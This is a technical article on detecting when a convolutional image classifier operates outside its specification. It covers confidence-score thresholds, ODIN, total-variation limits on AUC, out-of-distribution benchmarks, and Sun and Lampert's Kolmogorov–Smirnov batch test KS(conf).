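# Statistical tests of whether a convolutional network is operating outside its specification

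## What it means for a classifier to operate outside its specification

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the products in a shop or the breeds of dog. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across the image in successive layers and output one number for each label. Developers test such a network on pictures kept out of its training, and if it labels enough of them correctly, they expect it to keep doing so in use. This expectation is justified only while the pictures in use resemble the test pictures. If someone mounts the camera upside down, the lens slips out of focus, or the shop starts to stock new products, the accuracy measured in the test is no longer a reliable guide to the network's accuracy in use.

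Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, say that a classifier operates *within-specs* when its inputs follow the distribution it was built and validated for, and *out-of-specs* when they do not. They propose detecting the change by comparing a batch of the network's confidence scores with scores recorded within-specs. In an extended version of the paper, Sun and Lampert (2019) stress that a system that makes no errors within-specs may perform at chance level or worse out-of-specs.

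### What the network puts out

Take a network with K labels. The last layer computes K raw scores s₁, …, s_K, and the softmax function turns them into the outputs

Y[k] = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).

Each Y[k] lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The full list is the softmax vector. The position of its largest entry gives the predicted label, and the entry itself is the confidence score, Z.

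The classifier always outputs a known label because the formula divides a total of 1 among the known labels, with no entry for "none of these", and one label has to get the largest share whatever the picture shows. The shares depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Subtracting 10 from every score changes nothing, because the factor exp(−10) cancels between the numerator and denominator. A picture that fits every label badly can therefore produce exactly the same vector as a picture that fits them all better.

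Sun and Lampert illustrate this with VGG19, a standard network of the time. The network correctly labels one photograph "ski", but labels the same photograph "shovel" when it is upside down. It labels a completely black image "web site" and random noise "tennis ball".

A classifier's answers to inputs outside its specification often come with low confidence, but nothing in the training guarantees this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has features that separate cats from dogs, it may get a confident label, although it looks like neither animal. The confidence score measures how clearly one known label beats the others, not how familiar the picture is.

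### Two definitions and a hypothesis

Sun and Lampert treat the input image as a random variable X with distribution P_X. They define a classifier as operating *out-of-specs* if P_X at prediction time differs from P_X at training time. The definition sets no threshold for the difference and does not mention accuracy, so a classifier can be operating out-of-specs even if all its predictions are correct.

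Ideally, one would test for this directly by comparing recent images with images from when the classifier was operating within its specification. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and no statistical test can reliably compare two samples of such images at any practical sample size. The softmax vector is smaller, but with a thousand labels it still has a thousand entries. The confidence score is easier to test because it is a single number between 0 and 1, and most classifiers in practical use report it.

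Since Z depends on X, it also has a distribution, P_Z. A classifier *predicts out-of-specs* if P_Z at prediction time differs from P_Z at training time. "Training time" is a little loose in both definitions, because in practice the comparison is with a reference set of images that are not in the training data but are known to be within-specs. Sun and Lampert hypothesize that testing for out-of-specs prediction can stand in for testing for out-of-specs operation. They add that the test must judge images in batches, because single scores were too weak a signal in their experiments.

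In one direction the substitution is safe, and the proof takes a few lines. A trained network is a fixed function, so write Z = g(X). For any value z, the probability that Z ≤ z equals the probability that X falls in the set of images with g(x) ≤ z. If P_X has not changed, the probability of that set has not changed either, and this holds for every z. Equal inputs give equal score distributions. Turned round: if the score distribution has really changed, so have the inputs. The detour through the scores therefore adds no false alarms of its own, and the ones that remain come from the luck of the draw in a finite batch. (The network does have to stay fixed. Install a new version, and the scores may shift over unchanged images.)

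P_X can change without changing P_Z, because g maps many different images to the same score. Suppose a network gives every photograph of a cat and every photograph of a bus a score of 0.9. Replacing all the cat photographs with bus photographs would change P_X greatly but leave P_Z the same.

Sun and Lampert mirrored 100,000 test images left to right and ran them through five networks. By the definition, all five networks were then operating out-of-specs. To compare the confidence scores before and after mirroring, Sun and Lampert estimated the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and their estimates were 0.02 or 0.03. Even batches of 10,000 images did not reliably reveal the change. Training had probably made the networks insensitive to left and right, either because the visual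 world is roughly symmetric or because the training images included mirrored copies. Missing this change seems harmless, since mirroring does not alter what kind of object an image shows. But an attacker who can adjust each image without changing its confidence score will defeat any test of confidence scores.

How well the scores stand in for the inputs is thus an empirical question. Sun and Lampert acknowledged in 2018 that a test on outputs could miss relevant changes, but reported that theirs did not seem to. Li and colleagues are far less optimistic about using outputs to detect foreign inputs. They argue that methods based on a classifier's uncertainty conflate being unsure with being out of distribution, and that larger models and more data do not fix this. Their criticism applies most strongly to decisions about single images. A batch test can still work even if every aeroplane gets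 a confident label, as long as the aeroplanes' scores, taken together, are distributed differently from those of the cats and dogs.

The tests can detect only changes in the images, because nobody supplies correct labels while the classifier is in use. They cannot detect a change in which label is correct for the same image. If a shop reclassifies tomatoes as fruit, the images and the classifier's scores stay the same, but every tomato now gets the wrong label.

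### Nothing odd on the conveyor belt

Sun and Lampert distinguish this problem from outlier detection, which looks for individual images unlike the training data. Suppose the training data covers a region A. If images start to arrive from a region B outside A, an outlier detector can find them, since each is unlike anything in A. But if only images from C, a part of A, arrive, or if images from C stop arriving, an outlier detector has nothing to find, because every image is of a familiar type.

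Their example is a supermarket checkout, where an unknown product is an outlier. If customers suddenly buy only cheap products, no single item is odd, but the distribution has changed. If expensive products used to make up a tenth of the images, their probability has dropped from 0.1 to 0, and the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is 0.1. If customers bought only expensive products instead, the distance would be 0.9, still with no unfamiliar images.

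An alarm would be useful here because a change in the mix of products may be due to a fault, such as a dead camera at one till. The accuracy that the developers measured may also no longer apply, since it was an average over the old mix. If the network classifies wine well and vegetables badly, changing their proportions changes its average accuracy, even though it handles each product exactly as before.

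### Specifications that someone wrote down

Engineers, however, usually use "specification" to mean a written list of the conditions under which a system may operate. For automated vehicles and aircraft, this is called the *operational design domain*, or ODD. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the ODD. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note from the law firm Sidley, lists its contents as geographic limits, types of road and their speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.

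Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, work through an example, a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Their ODD has four items:

- the runway has its distinctive markings;
- the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway;
- the whole runway is visible in the image;
- it is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other bad weather.

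The cone is defined by a table of ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track and at most 10 degrees of roll to either side. A monitor can check these ranges without the network, using position and attitude from the aircraft's other sensors.

An ODD of this sort specifies which individual images are allowed, while a distribution also includes how often each kind occurs. Data can therefore satisfy the ODD and still differ in distribution from the training data. The supermarket without expensive goods would satisfy any sensible list of permitted products, and landing images all taken from exactly 3 nautical miles out would satisfy the distance rule. Images outside the ODD can also be statistically ordinary. When Dario and colleagues checked the training images of a public runway dataset against the cone, only 7,868 of 12,212 (about 64%) lay inside it. They discarded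 the rest before training. Had they kept them, more than a third of the training images would have been outside the written ODD.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, observe that experts draw up written lists early in development and often leave them incomplete. The range of a single parameter may be clear, but it can be almost impossible to specify in advance how parameters depend on one another, as landing speed does on weather and visibility. Stefani (2026) adds that having an ODD, which is often "a mere list", falls short of demonstrating that tests have covered it. Dario and colleagues point out that people mostly turn to machine learning where nobody can write a full specification. For a general photo classifier, it is hard to say what the list would contain, so the data are more or less the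 specification and the statistical sense is the natural one.

Aviation guidance combines the two. One of the machine learning objectives of EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, is that a system can monitor whether its inputs stay inside the ODD "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) presents the ODD as a table and likewise requires it to contain both ranges and distributions.

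Dario and colleagues, however, would not count a test of confidence scores as a monitor of the data. They put every method that uses a network's outputs in a separate class, because an anomalous output could come from an unusual image or from the network's error on an ordinary one. They are right about a single image, but the problem matters less for a batch and a fixed network. As argued earlier, the reference scores already reflect how often the network errs on ordinary images, so a real shift away from those scores must come from the images.

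### What a usable test needs

A test's false positive rate is the share of within-specs cases in which it raises an alarm, and its true positive rate is the share of out-of-specs cases in which it does. A case is one image or one batch, depending on the test. Judging a test requires both rates, since a test that always raises an alarm has a perfect true positive rate.

In practice, the false positive rate is the first concern. Sun and Lampert expect out-of-specs conditions to be rare, perhaps absent for the whole life of a system, so nearly all alarms could be false. If a test runs once an hour with a false positive rate of 1%, a year of operation within specification produces about 88 false alarms. At a rate of 0.01%, it produces about one. People who get too many false alarms start to ignore them or switch the test off, which is known as alarm fatigue, and the true positive rate then no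 longer matters. A test must therefore be *tunable*, meaning that the user can set the target false positive rate, α, to any level, ideally without interrupting the system.

Sun and Lampert list five further requirements. One is that a test should be *passive*, meaning that it raises an alarm for a human to investigate but does not change the classifier's behaviour. They want this because they expect practitioners to accept such a test more easily than one that blocks predictions or adapts the classifier by itself. Of the five requirements, this one depends most on the setting. The runway monitors of Dario and colleagues reject inputs, with the drawback that they sometimes discard pictures the network would have handled correctly. But on final approach, an alarm for someone to investigate later is not much help.

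The test should be *agnostic*, meaning it needs no advance knowledge of how the data might change. Many published methods don't meet this requirement because they assume that some examples of the out-of-specs data are already available. In a real deployment, nobody has such examples until the data has changed, and a test fitted to blurred images may fail to detect images of a new product.

The other requirements concern the classifier. *Universal* means that the same procedure works for different network architectures, so a new architecture does not make it obsolete. *Pretrained-ready* means that it needs no special steps during training. Most users lack the expertise and computing power to train a network from scratch and use one that somebody else has trained, so they cannot add a safeguard during training. *Black-box ready* means that the test needs no access to the network's weights or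 intermediate layers, which sellers of commercial classifiers rarely disclose. The test can use only the input images and the classifier's output, so a confidence test will not work on a product that returns only a label.

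## Judging one image at a time by its confidence, and the limit of doing so

The simplest test that meets all six requirements raises an alarm whenever an image's confidence score falls below a fixed threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for later methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). An operator can choose the threshold using only the scores of a reference set. With 10,000 reference images and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about the 100th-lowest score, and roughly one in a hundred within-specs images will fall below it in use.

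Hendrycks and Gimpel tried this on networks for small images and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a random within-specs image scores higher than a random out-of-specs one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the AUC against photographs of scenes was 0.95. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was 0.91. For a network for handwritten digits, the AUC against letters in printed typefaces was only 0.85.

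The digit network also gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. That figure makes no sense as a probability, but the AUC against noise was 0.90 because real digits mostly scored even higher. The test depends on where a score lies among the reference scores, so it can work even when the scores are useless as probabilities.

Dario and colleagues point out that a low confidence score is ambiguous, because within-specs images that the network mislabels also tend to score low. On CIFAR-10, the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.93.

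### ODIN: changing the score before applying the threshold

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, a method meant to push within-specs and out-of-specs scores further apart without retraining the network. ODIN changes the score in two steps and then applies a threshold as before.

The first step is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a number T before the softmax:

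S_k(x; T) = exp(s_k/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_K/T)).

Setting T = 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A large T pushes all the outputs towards 1/K, which looks like a waste of information, but it also changes how images rank against one another. For large T, the largest output is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (s_max − s_mean)/T),

where s_max is the largest raw score and s_mean is the average of all K. The ranking then depends on how far the winning label stands above the average label. At T = 1 it depends mainly on the winner's closest rivals, because the exponential makes the rest negligible.

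Suppose a network has the labels dog, cat, car and truck. A photograph of a dog might get raw scores of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for each vehicle, since dogs look rather like cats and nothing like trucks. A foreign image might get 5 for one label and 1 for each of the others. At T = 1 the network's confidence is 0.88 for the dog and 0.95 for the foreign image, so the foreign image wrongly ranks higher. At T = 1000 the dog gets 0.2514 and the foreign image 0.2508, so a threshold can separate them. Liang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real networks, where the raw scores for labels other than the top one were more spread out on familiar images than on foreign ones. Raising T above about 100 helped little further.

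The second step alters the image slightly:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)),

where S(x; T) is the largest output. The gradient ∇ₓ log S gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the logarithm of the score rises as that value rises. ODIN moves each value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, runs the altered image through the network, and compares the new score with the threshold. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the score rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, even among images that start with the same score. Familiar images therefore gain more from the change.

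Computing the gradient takes backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to the pixels through every layer and needs the weights of all of them, so ODIN is not black-box ready. It also adds a backward pass and a second forward pass for every image. (Temperature scaling alone is less demanding. The logarithms of the softmax vector equal the raw scores up to a common constant, so anyone who has the full vector to enough decimal places can apply it. The confidence score alone isn't enough.)

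ODIN as first published was not fully agnostic either, because Liang and colleagues picked T and ε separately for each foreign dataset, using 1,000 of its images. They reported, however, that the choice of tuning images hardly seemed to matter. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search for ε so that it needs no foreign images.

Papers in this field usually set the test to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images and report the share of foreign images it misses. They call this share the "false positive rate" because they count familiar images as the positives. ODIN cut the misses from 34.7% to 4.3% for a DenseNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and shown cropped foreign images from TinyImageNet. It helped far less when the foreign images closely resembled the familiar ones. When Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as foreign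 data, the misses fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### A ceiling for any test of a single score

Part of the difficulty lies in the scores themselves, and no choice of threshold can remove it. Let P be the distribution of the scores within-specs and Q their distribution out-of-specs. A test that uses one score amounts to a set A of scores that trigger the alarm. For the confidence threshold, A contains everything below the threshold, but it could just as well consist of several separate intervals. The false positive rate (FPR) is P(A) and the true positive rate (TPR) is Q(A), so the difference between them is Q(A) − P(A). The total variation distance (TV) is by definition the largest difference that any set can produce. Hence

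TPR − FPR ≤ TV.

Sun and Lampert credit this inequality to Kailath, with a correction by Toussaint. It holds even for someone who knows both distributions perfectly. A randomized test does no better, because its rates are averages over several sets A. Certainty about individual images would require a TV of 1, which means that the two distributions do not overlap.

The inequality also limits the AUC. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, both rates climb from 0 to 1, and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate traces the ROC curve. The AUC is the area under this curve. Since the true positive rate can exceed neither FPR + TV nor 1, the whole curve lies under min(1, FPR + TV). This shuts it out of a right-angled triangle in the upper left corner of the unit square. The triangle's two legs have length 1 − TV, so its area is ½(1 − TV)², and

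AUC ≤ 1 − ½(1 − TV)² = ½(1 + 2TV − TV²).

With a TV of 0.2, the triangle has an area of 0.32, so the AUC cannot exceed 0.68. A threshold could reach 0.68 only if a fifth of the out-of-specs images scored below every within-specs image, and real score distributions rarely split so cleanly.

An operator might tolerate a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, with a TV of 0.2, the true positive rate is at most 21%. Suppose a system handles 100,000 images a day, of which 100 are foreign. The test then raises about a thousand false alarms a day and catches at most 21 of the foreign images.

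### Five ImageNet networks

Sun and Lampert measured how much this limit matters in practice. They used the five networks from their mirroring experiment, all trained on ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. The within-specs data were the same 100,000 test images, unmirrored. The foreign data were 7,913 photographs from AwA2, showing ten kinds of animal missing from ImageNet's classes, and the 3,456 video frames of DAVIS, which differ from ImageNet in content and in features such as motion blur.

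The confidence scores did shift, but there was no drastic move towards low values. For AwA2 the estimated TV was below 0.2 on every network, which puts the ceiling at 0.68. These are the AUCs with the plain confidence score and with ODIN:

| Network | AwA2, plain | AwA2, ODIN | DAVIS, plain | DAVIS, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet25 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
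| ResNet50 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| VGG19 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| NASNetAlarge | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On two of the networks, the plain score barely beat chance at spotting the new animals. More accurate classifiers were not always better at detection. NASNetAlarge made the fewest labelling errors of the five, yet ResNet50 did better in every column. The ODIN figures are optimistic because Sun and Lampert tried many temperatures and perturbation sizes on the test data and reported the best AUC for each case. Even so, ODIN raised the AUC by at most 0.07.

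Tests that judge one image at a time by its confidence cannot detect a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same ordinary within-specs picture, because each copy looks like any other within-specs image. Averaged over the pictures on which the camera might freeze, the AUC is exactly 0.5.

The AUC ceiling of 0.68 applies only to tests that use plain confidence, the score whose TV Sun and Lampert measured. ODIN computes a different score with its own TV and ceiling, so ResNet50 with ODIN can exceed 0.68, and it reaches 0.71 on AwA2. By the same formula, an AUC of 0.71 requires a TV of at least 0.24.

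Images usually differ much more than their confidence scores do. Every set of scores corresponds to a set of images, so the TV between two collections of images is at least as large as the TV between any scores computed from them. Anyone with the list of ImageNet classes can see that a giraffe is not on it, whatever confidence the network assigns. The confidence score discards most of the information that separates the giraffe from the familiar images, and a score that keeps more of it can do better. Rescaling the confidence, for instance so that a score of 0.9 means the label is right nine times out of ten, does not change how well it separates the two collections if the images stay in the same order. ODIN can exceed the limit on confidence alone because it also uses the other raw scores and the gradient.

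The ceiling also depends on judging each image alone. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies the same AUC formula to detectors of machine-written text and shows that the total variation distance grows with the number of samples judged together, which is the reason for testing images in batches.

### How far newer scores have moved

The 2019 figures are now out of date, and researchers have since published many more single-image scores, which they commonly compare on OpenOOD. This benchmark pairs ImageNet with "far" datasets, such as close-ups of textures, and "near" ones that are harder to tell from ImageNet. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tabulates results for ResNet50. The last two columns below give the share of foreign images missed at a false positive rate of 5%.

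| Score | Needs more than the outputs? | AUC, far | AUC, near | Missed, far | Missed, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | no | 0.85 | 0.76 | 51% | 66% |
| ODIN | yes | 0.89 | 0.75 | 44% | 73% |
| GEN | no | 0.90 | 0.77 | 36% | 65% |
| Bounding boxes | yes | 0.95 | 0.79 | 22% | 66% |
| SCALE | yes | 0.97 | 0.81 | 17% | 60% |

SCALE adjusts the activations in the network's second-to-last layer before computing a score. Yahiaoui and colleagues' own bounding-box method records the ranges of many internal quantities over groups of training images, then counts how many of a new image's values fall outside them. On far data, both methods miss less than half as many images as plain confidence does. Progress has been slow on near data, where the best score in the table still misses three in five foreign images. The 5% setting is also generous, since it would mean 5,000 false alarms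 in every 100,000 within-specs images.

Some recent tests that rely only on the network's outputs use the raw scores instead of the softmax vector, because the softmax discards the scores' overall level. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) argues that the softmax also blurs fine differences between classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces LogitGap, a raw-score method that beats plain confidence and ODIN on average on ResNet50. Tests of this kind can be used without the network's weights if the seller discloses the raw scores.

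Methods that work inside the network can depend heavily on its architecture. ASH, which also edits the activations in the second-to-last layer, has an AUC of 0.96 on the far data with ResNet50. Yahiaoui and colleagues list an AUC of only 0.52 for it on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, while plain confidence gets 0.86. Results may not carry over between applications either. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors that do well on varied image collections such as ImageNet get worse when the classifier covers one narrow domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection. A classifier for supermarket products may well be closer to that case than to ImageNet.

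Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, tested detection when noise, blur or bad weather degrades both familiar and foreign images. On RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network, the AUC of plain confidence fell from 0.87 on clean images to 0.73 on degraded ones. ODIN fell only from 0.82 to 0.80, so it was worse than plain confidence on clean images but better on degraded ones. ViM, which relies on stored statistics of the training images' internal features, fell from 0.88 to 0.30, meaning that it usually scored a degraded familiar image as more foreign than a degraded foreign one.

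Lee and colleagues' own method, DART, scored 0.96 and 0.89. It provisionally sorts each incoming batch into familiar and foreign images, keeps a running average of each group's internal activations, and scores an image by its distance from the two averages. It therefore doesn't rely only on the network's output or judge each image strictly on its own. In the main experiments, half of every batch was foreign, so DART had many foreign images from which to compute its average.

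Using a better network can improve detection as much as using a better score. Lee and colleagues also tested CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text and can classify an image by comparing it with the class names. A plain threshold on CLIP's confidence had an AUC of 0.96 on the clean images, compared with 0.87 for RegNetY-16GF with the same foreign datasets. CLIP's AUC fell to 0.81 on spoiled images.

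These benchmarks test whether a detector can tell if an image shows one of the known classes, which is a narrower question than whether the classifier is operating out-of-specs. Lee and colleagues count a badly blurred dog as familiar, so flagging it lowers a detector's score. Sun and Lampert, however, treat an out-of-focus lens as a change that should raise an alarm.

An image can also show none of a network's classes without a detector flagging it. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a benchmark from 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that show none of its thousand classes. One of them, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. Because these images came through the same collection process as the rest, a detector cannot rely on differences in photographic style. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks trained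 or fine-tuned on ImageNet. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best combination of detector and network missed 64.4% of the images. On six of the eight networks, the best detector was one that measures distances between internal features. Even when they added models of the CLIP type, no combination missed fewer than 51%.

However, all 655 images are within-specs by Sun and Lampert's definition. They make up 1.3% of the 50,000 validation images that Sun and Lampert used as their reference set, so a test for a change in the distribution should raise an alarm only if the share of such images rises or falls.

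## Testing a batch of confidence scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

Suppose that 10% of within-specs images score below 0.3, and that after some change 30% do. One low score could easily come from either situation. But a batch of 1,000 images would contain about 100 low scores before the change and about 300 after it, with standard deviations of only about 9 and 14. An alarm that goes off at 200 low scores would almost never give a false alarm or miss the change.

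Someone has to choose the cut-off of 0.3 in advance, but an agnostic test cannot assume where the scores will move. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic avoids this choice by comparing the shares below every possible cut-off and keeping the largest difference. Sun and Lampert apply it to confidence scores in a procedure they call KS(conf). The calibration step runs once, and the batch test runs repeatedly while the classifier is in use, for example once an hour.

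### Calibration

Calibration records what within-specs scores look like. Sun and Lampert mean it to happen when someone installs the system at its destination, while an expert is still there to make sure that conditions really are within-specs. The network classifies the n reference images, and the procedure sorts their confidence scores so that Z₁ < Z₂ < … < Z_n. It adds Z₀ = 0 and Z_{n+1} = 1 at the ends and estimates the cumulative distribution function F, where F(p) is the share of within-specs images that score at most p:

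F(p) = k/(n+1) + (p − Z_k) / ((n+1)(Z_{k+1} − Z_k)), for p between Z_k and Z_{k+1}.

The cumulative curve rises in a straight line from each reference score to the next, by 1/(n+1) each time. Unlike a histogram, it needs no bins. Confidence scores crowd together near the top of the range, so with bins of equal width, a few would hold most of the images and the rest would be nearly empty.

The formula divides by Z_{k+1} − Z_k, so no two reference scores may be equal. Sun and Lampert break ties by adding a little random noise. Ties can be common, because a confident network that computes in 32-bit arithmetic can output exactly 1 for many images. The batch then needs the same noise as the reference set. Suppose a fifth of the reference scores were exactly 1. After the noise is added, they take up the top fifth of the curve, from 0.8 to 1, but a batch score of exactly 1 without noise lands at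 the very end. A fifth of an ordinary batch would land there and produce a gap of nearly 0.2, which is enough for a false alarm in any batch of a hundred or more.

### From a batch to a single number

The batch test first replaces each new score Z with Z′ = F(Z), which is roughly the score's rank among the reference scores, written as a fraction. If the classifier is still within-specs, the Z′ values spread evenly between 0 and 1: about a tenth of them lie below 0.1, about half below 0.5. Their cumulative curve should therefore follow the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is the cumulative curve of the uniform distribution. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the batch's own curve and this line. With the m values in ascending order,

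KS = max( max_k {Z′_k − (k−1)/m}, max_k {k/m − Z′_k} ), for k = 1, …, m.

The batch's curve is a staircase that jumps from (k−1)/m to k/m at the k-th value and stays flat in between, while the line rises steadily. The gap must therefore be largest just before or just after a jump, so 2m subtractions are enough to find it.

For example, n = 4 reference scores of 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.98 divide the range from 0 to 1 into five intervals. F rises by 0.2 over each interval, so F(0.50) = 0.2, F(0.80) = 0.4, F(0.90) = 0.6 and F(0.98) = 0.8. Suppose a batch of m = 3 images has scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85. The score 0.65 is halfway between 0.50 and 0.80, so it maps to 0.3, halfway between 0.2 and 0.4. The other two scores are interpolated the same way.

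| k | Score | Z′ | Z′ − (k−1)/3 | k/3 − Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.50 |

The largest entry in the last two columns is 0.50, so KS = 0.50. All three images fall in the lower half of the reference range, where only half of them should be.

A gap of 0.50 is too small to raise an alarm with only three images, even though it looks suspicious. Sun and Lampert's table gives a threshold of 0.829 for a batch of three and a target false positive rate of α = 1%. With three images, the gap exceeds 0.829 only if all three Z′ values lie below 0.171 or all three lie above 0.829. For uniform values, the probability of this is 2 × 0.171³, which is 0.01. The gap of 0.50 is also below the threshold for a target of 10%, which is 0.636.

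(Anyone who implements the test should take the formulas from the 2019 journal version, as here. In the 2018 preprint, Sun and Lampert put minus signs in front of both maxima. For the toy batch that version of the statistic comes to −0.16, and a negative number never exceeds a threshold. The preprint also calls F the inverse of the cumulative distribution function, though it is the function itself, and divides by n where the journal has n + 1, so that the curve ends slightly above 1.)

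### Setting the threshold

For larger batches nobody needs to enumerate cases. Kolmogorov proved in 1933 that, for a batch that does come from the reference distribution, the probability that √m · KS exceeds z approaches

2(e^(−2z²) − e^(−8z²) + e^(−18z²) − …)

as m grows. At the small probabilities that matter for alarms, all terms after the first are negligible. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, calculate that if z makes the first term exactly 0.01, the whole series comes to 0.009999999. So it is enough to set the first term equal to α, with z = θ√m, and solve for the threshold θ:

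θ ≈ √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ).

These are the formula's values beside the published ones, which come from the exact distribution:

| Batch size m | α = 1%, published | α = 1%, formula | α = 0.01%, published | α = 0.01%, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.829 | 0.940 | 0.963 | 1.285 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.515 | 0.655 | 0.704 |
| 100 | 0.161 | 0.163 | 0.220 | 0.223 |
| 1,000 | 0.0513 | 0.0515 | 0.0702 | 0.0704 |
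| 10,000 | 0.0163 | 0.0163 | 0.0222 | 0.0223 |

From a hundred images upwards the difference hardly matters. For very small batches the formula is too cautious, and a threshold of 1.285 is useless, since the gap can never exceed 1. (The published table has a slip of its own: at α = 50% it lists the same threshold, 0.342, for batches of 5 and of 10. No sensible operator would run the test at that setting.)

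In every row, the formula is at least as high as the published value. This is no accident. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, or DKW, guarantees for every batch size m and every ε that

P(KS > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²)

when the batch comes from the reference distribution. The formula's threshold therefore never produces more false alarms than intended, provided that F is accurate and the images are independent of one another, which successive video frames are not. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, traces the history. The three statisticians proved a bound of this form in 1956, Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best constant in 1958, and Massart established it in 1990. The constant is what makes the inequality usable here, because without a definite number in front of the exponential one could not compute a threshold from it.

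If half of all within-specs images score below a given cut-off, the share in a batch of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 0.0158. A two-sided test at that cut-off alone, with α = 1%, would need a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations. The KS threshold of 0.0513 is about 3.2 standard deviations. It is modestly higher because the KS test checks every cut-off, so there is no need to choose one.

A stricter target also requires only a modestly higher threshold, because it depends on α only through a logarithm. Lowering α from 1% to 0.01% raises the threshold for 1,000 images by a little over a third. The closed formula uses only α and m, so an operator can change the target at any time without repeating the calibration or keeping the reference images.

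### Why one threshold fits every network

The same table of thresholds applies to all five networks that Sun and Lampert tested, although their score distributions differ greatly. MobileNet25 has a fairly flat distribution, VGG19's scores cluster near 1, and NASNetAlarge's distribution peaks around 0.9.

The reason is that converting Z to Z′ gives a uniform distribution whatever shape F has, as long as the scores have no ties. For any u between 0 and 1, let z be the score with F(z) = u. Then Z′ ≤ u exactly when Z ≤ z, which has probability F(z) = u. The test is called *distribution-free* because it uses m uniform numbers, whose distribution doesn't depend on the network. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) relies on the same property when it takes its critical values from a precomputed table.

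Only the false positive rate is independent of the network in this way. The network strongly affects how large a gap a given change produces, and therefore how soon the test detects it.

The same argument explains why overconfidence does no harm. A developer might correct scores that are too high with a formula that lowers them but preserves their order, for example by turning 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.9 into 0.7. If the developer applies it to both the reference scores and the batch, every batch score stays between the same two reference scores. Its Z′ may still change, because the straight-line interpolation can place it at a different point between them, but the change is less than 1/(n+1). With 50,000 reference images, KS therefore changes by less than 0.00002.

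Sun and Lampert conclude that the test is compatible with score calibration techniques and that these do not affect its outcome. Corrections that preserve the order of the confidence scores do leave the outcome unchanged, but temperature scaling can change it because it can reverse the order of two images, as it did with the dog and the foreign image. KS(conf) still works after temperature scaling, with the same thresholds, but it then tests a different score, so it needs a new reference curve and may detect different things.

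### How many images a batch needs

Sun and Lampert point out that the KS test has *asymptotic power 1*, where power means the true positive rate. If the score distribution differs from the reference at all, the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the batch size m grows. Let D be the largest vertical distance between the true cumulative curves of the two score distributions. As m grows, the KS statistic converges to D, while the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. If D is above zero, the threshold eventually falls below it.

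This guarantee covers only differences between score distributions. If buses replace cats and have the same distribution of scores, no batch is large enough to detect the change. The guarantee also doesn't give the required batch size, which has to come from an inequality that holds for finite batches.

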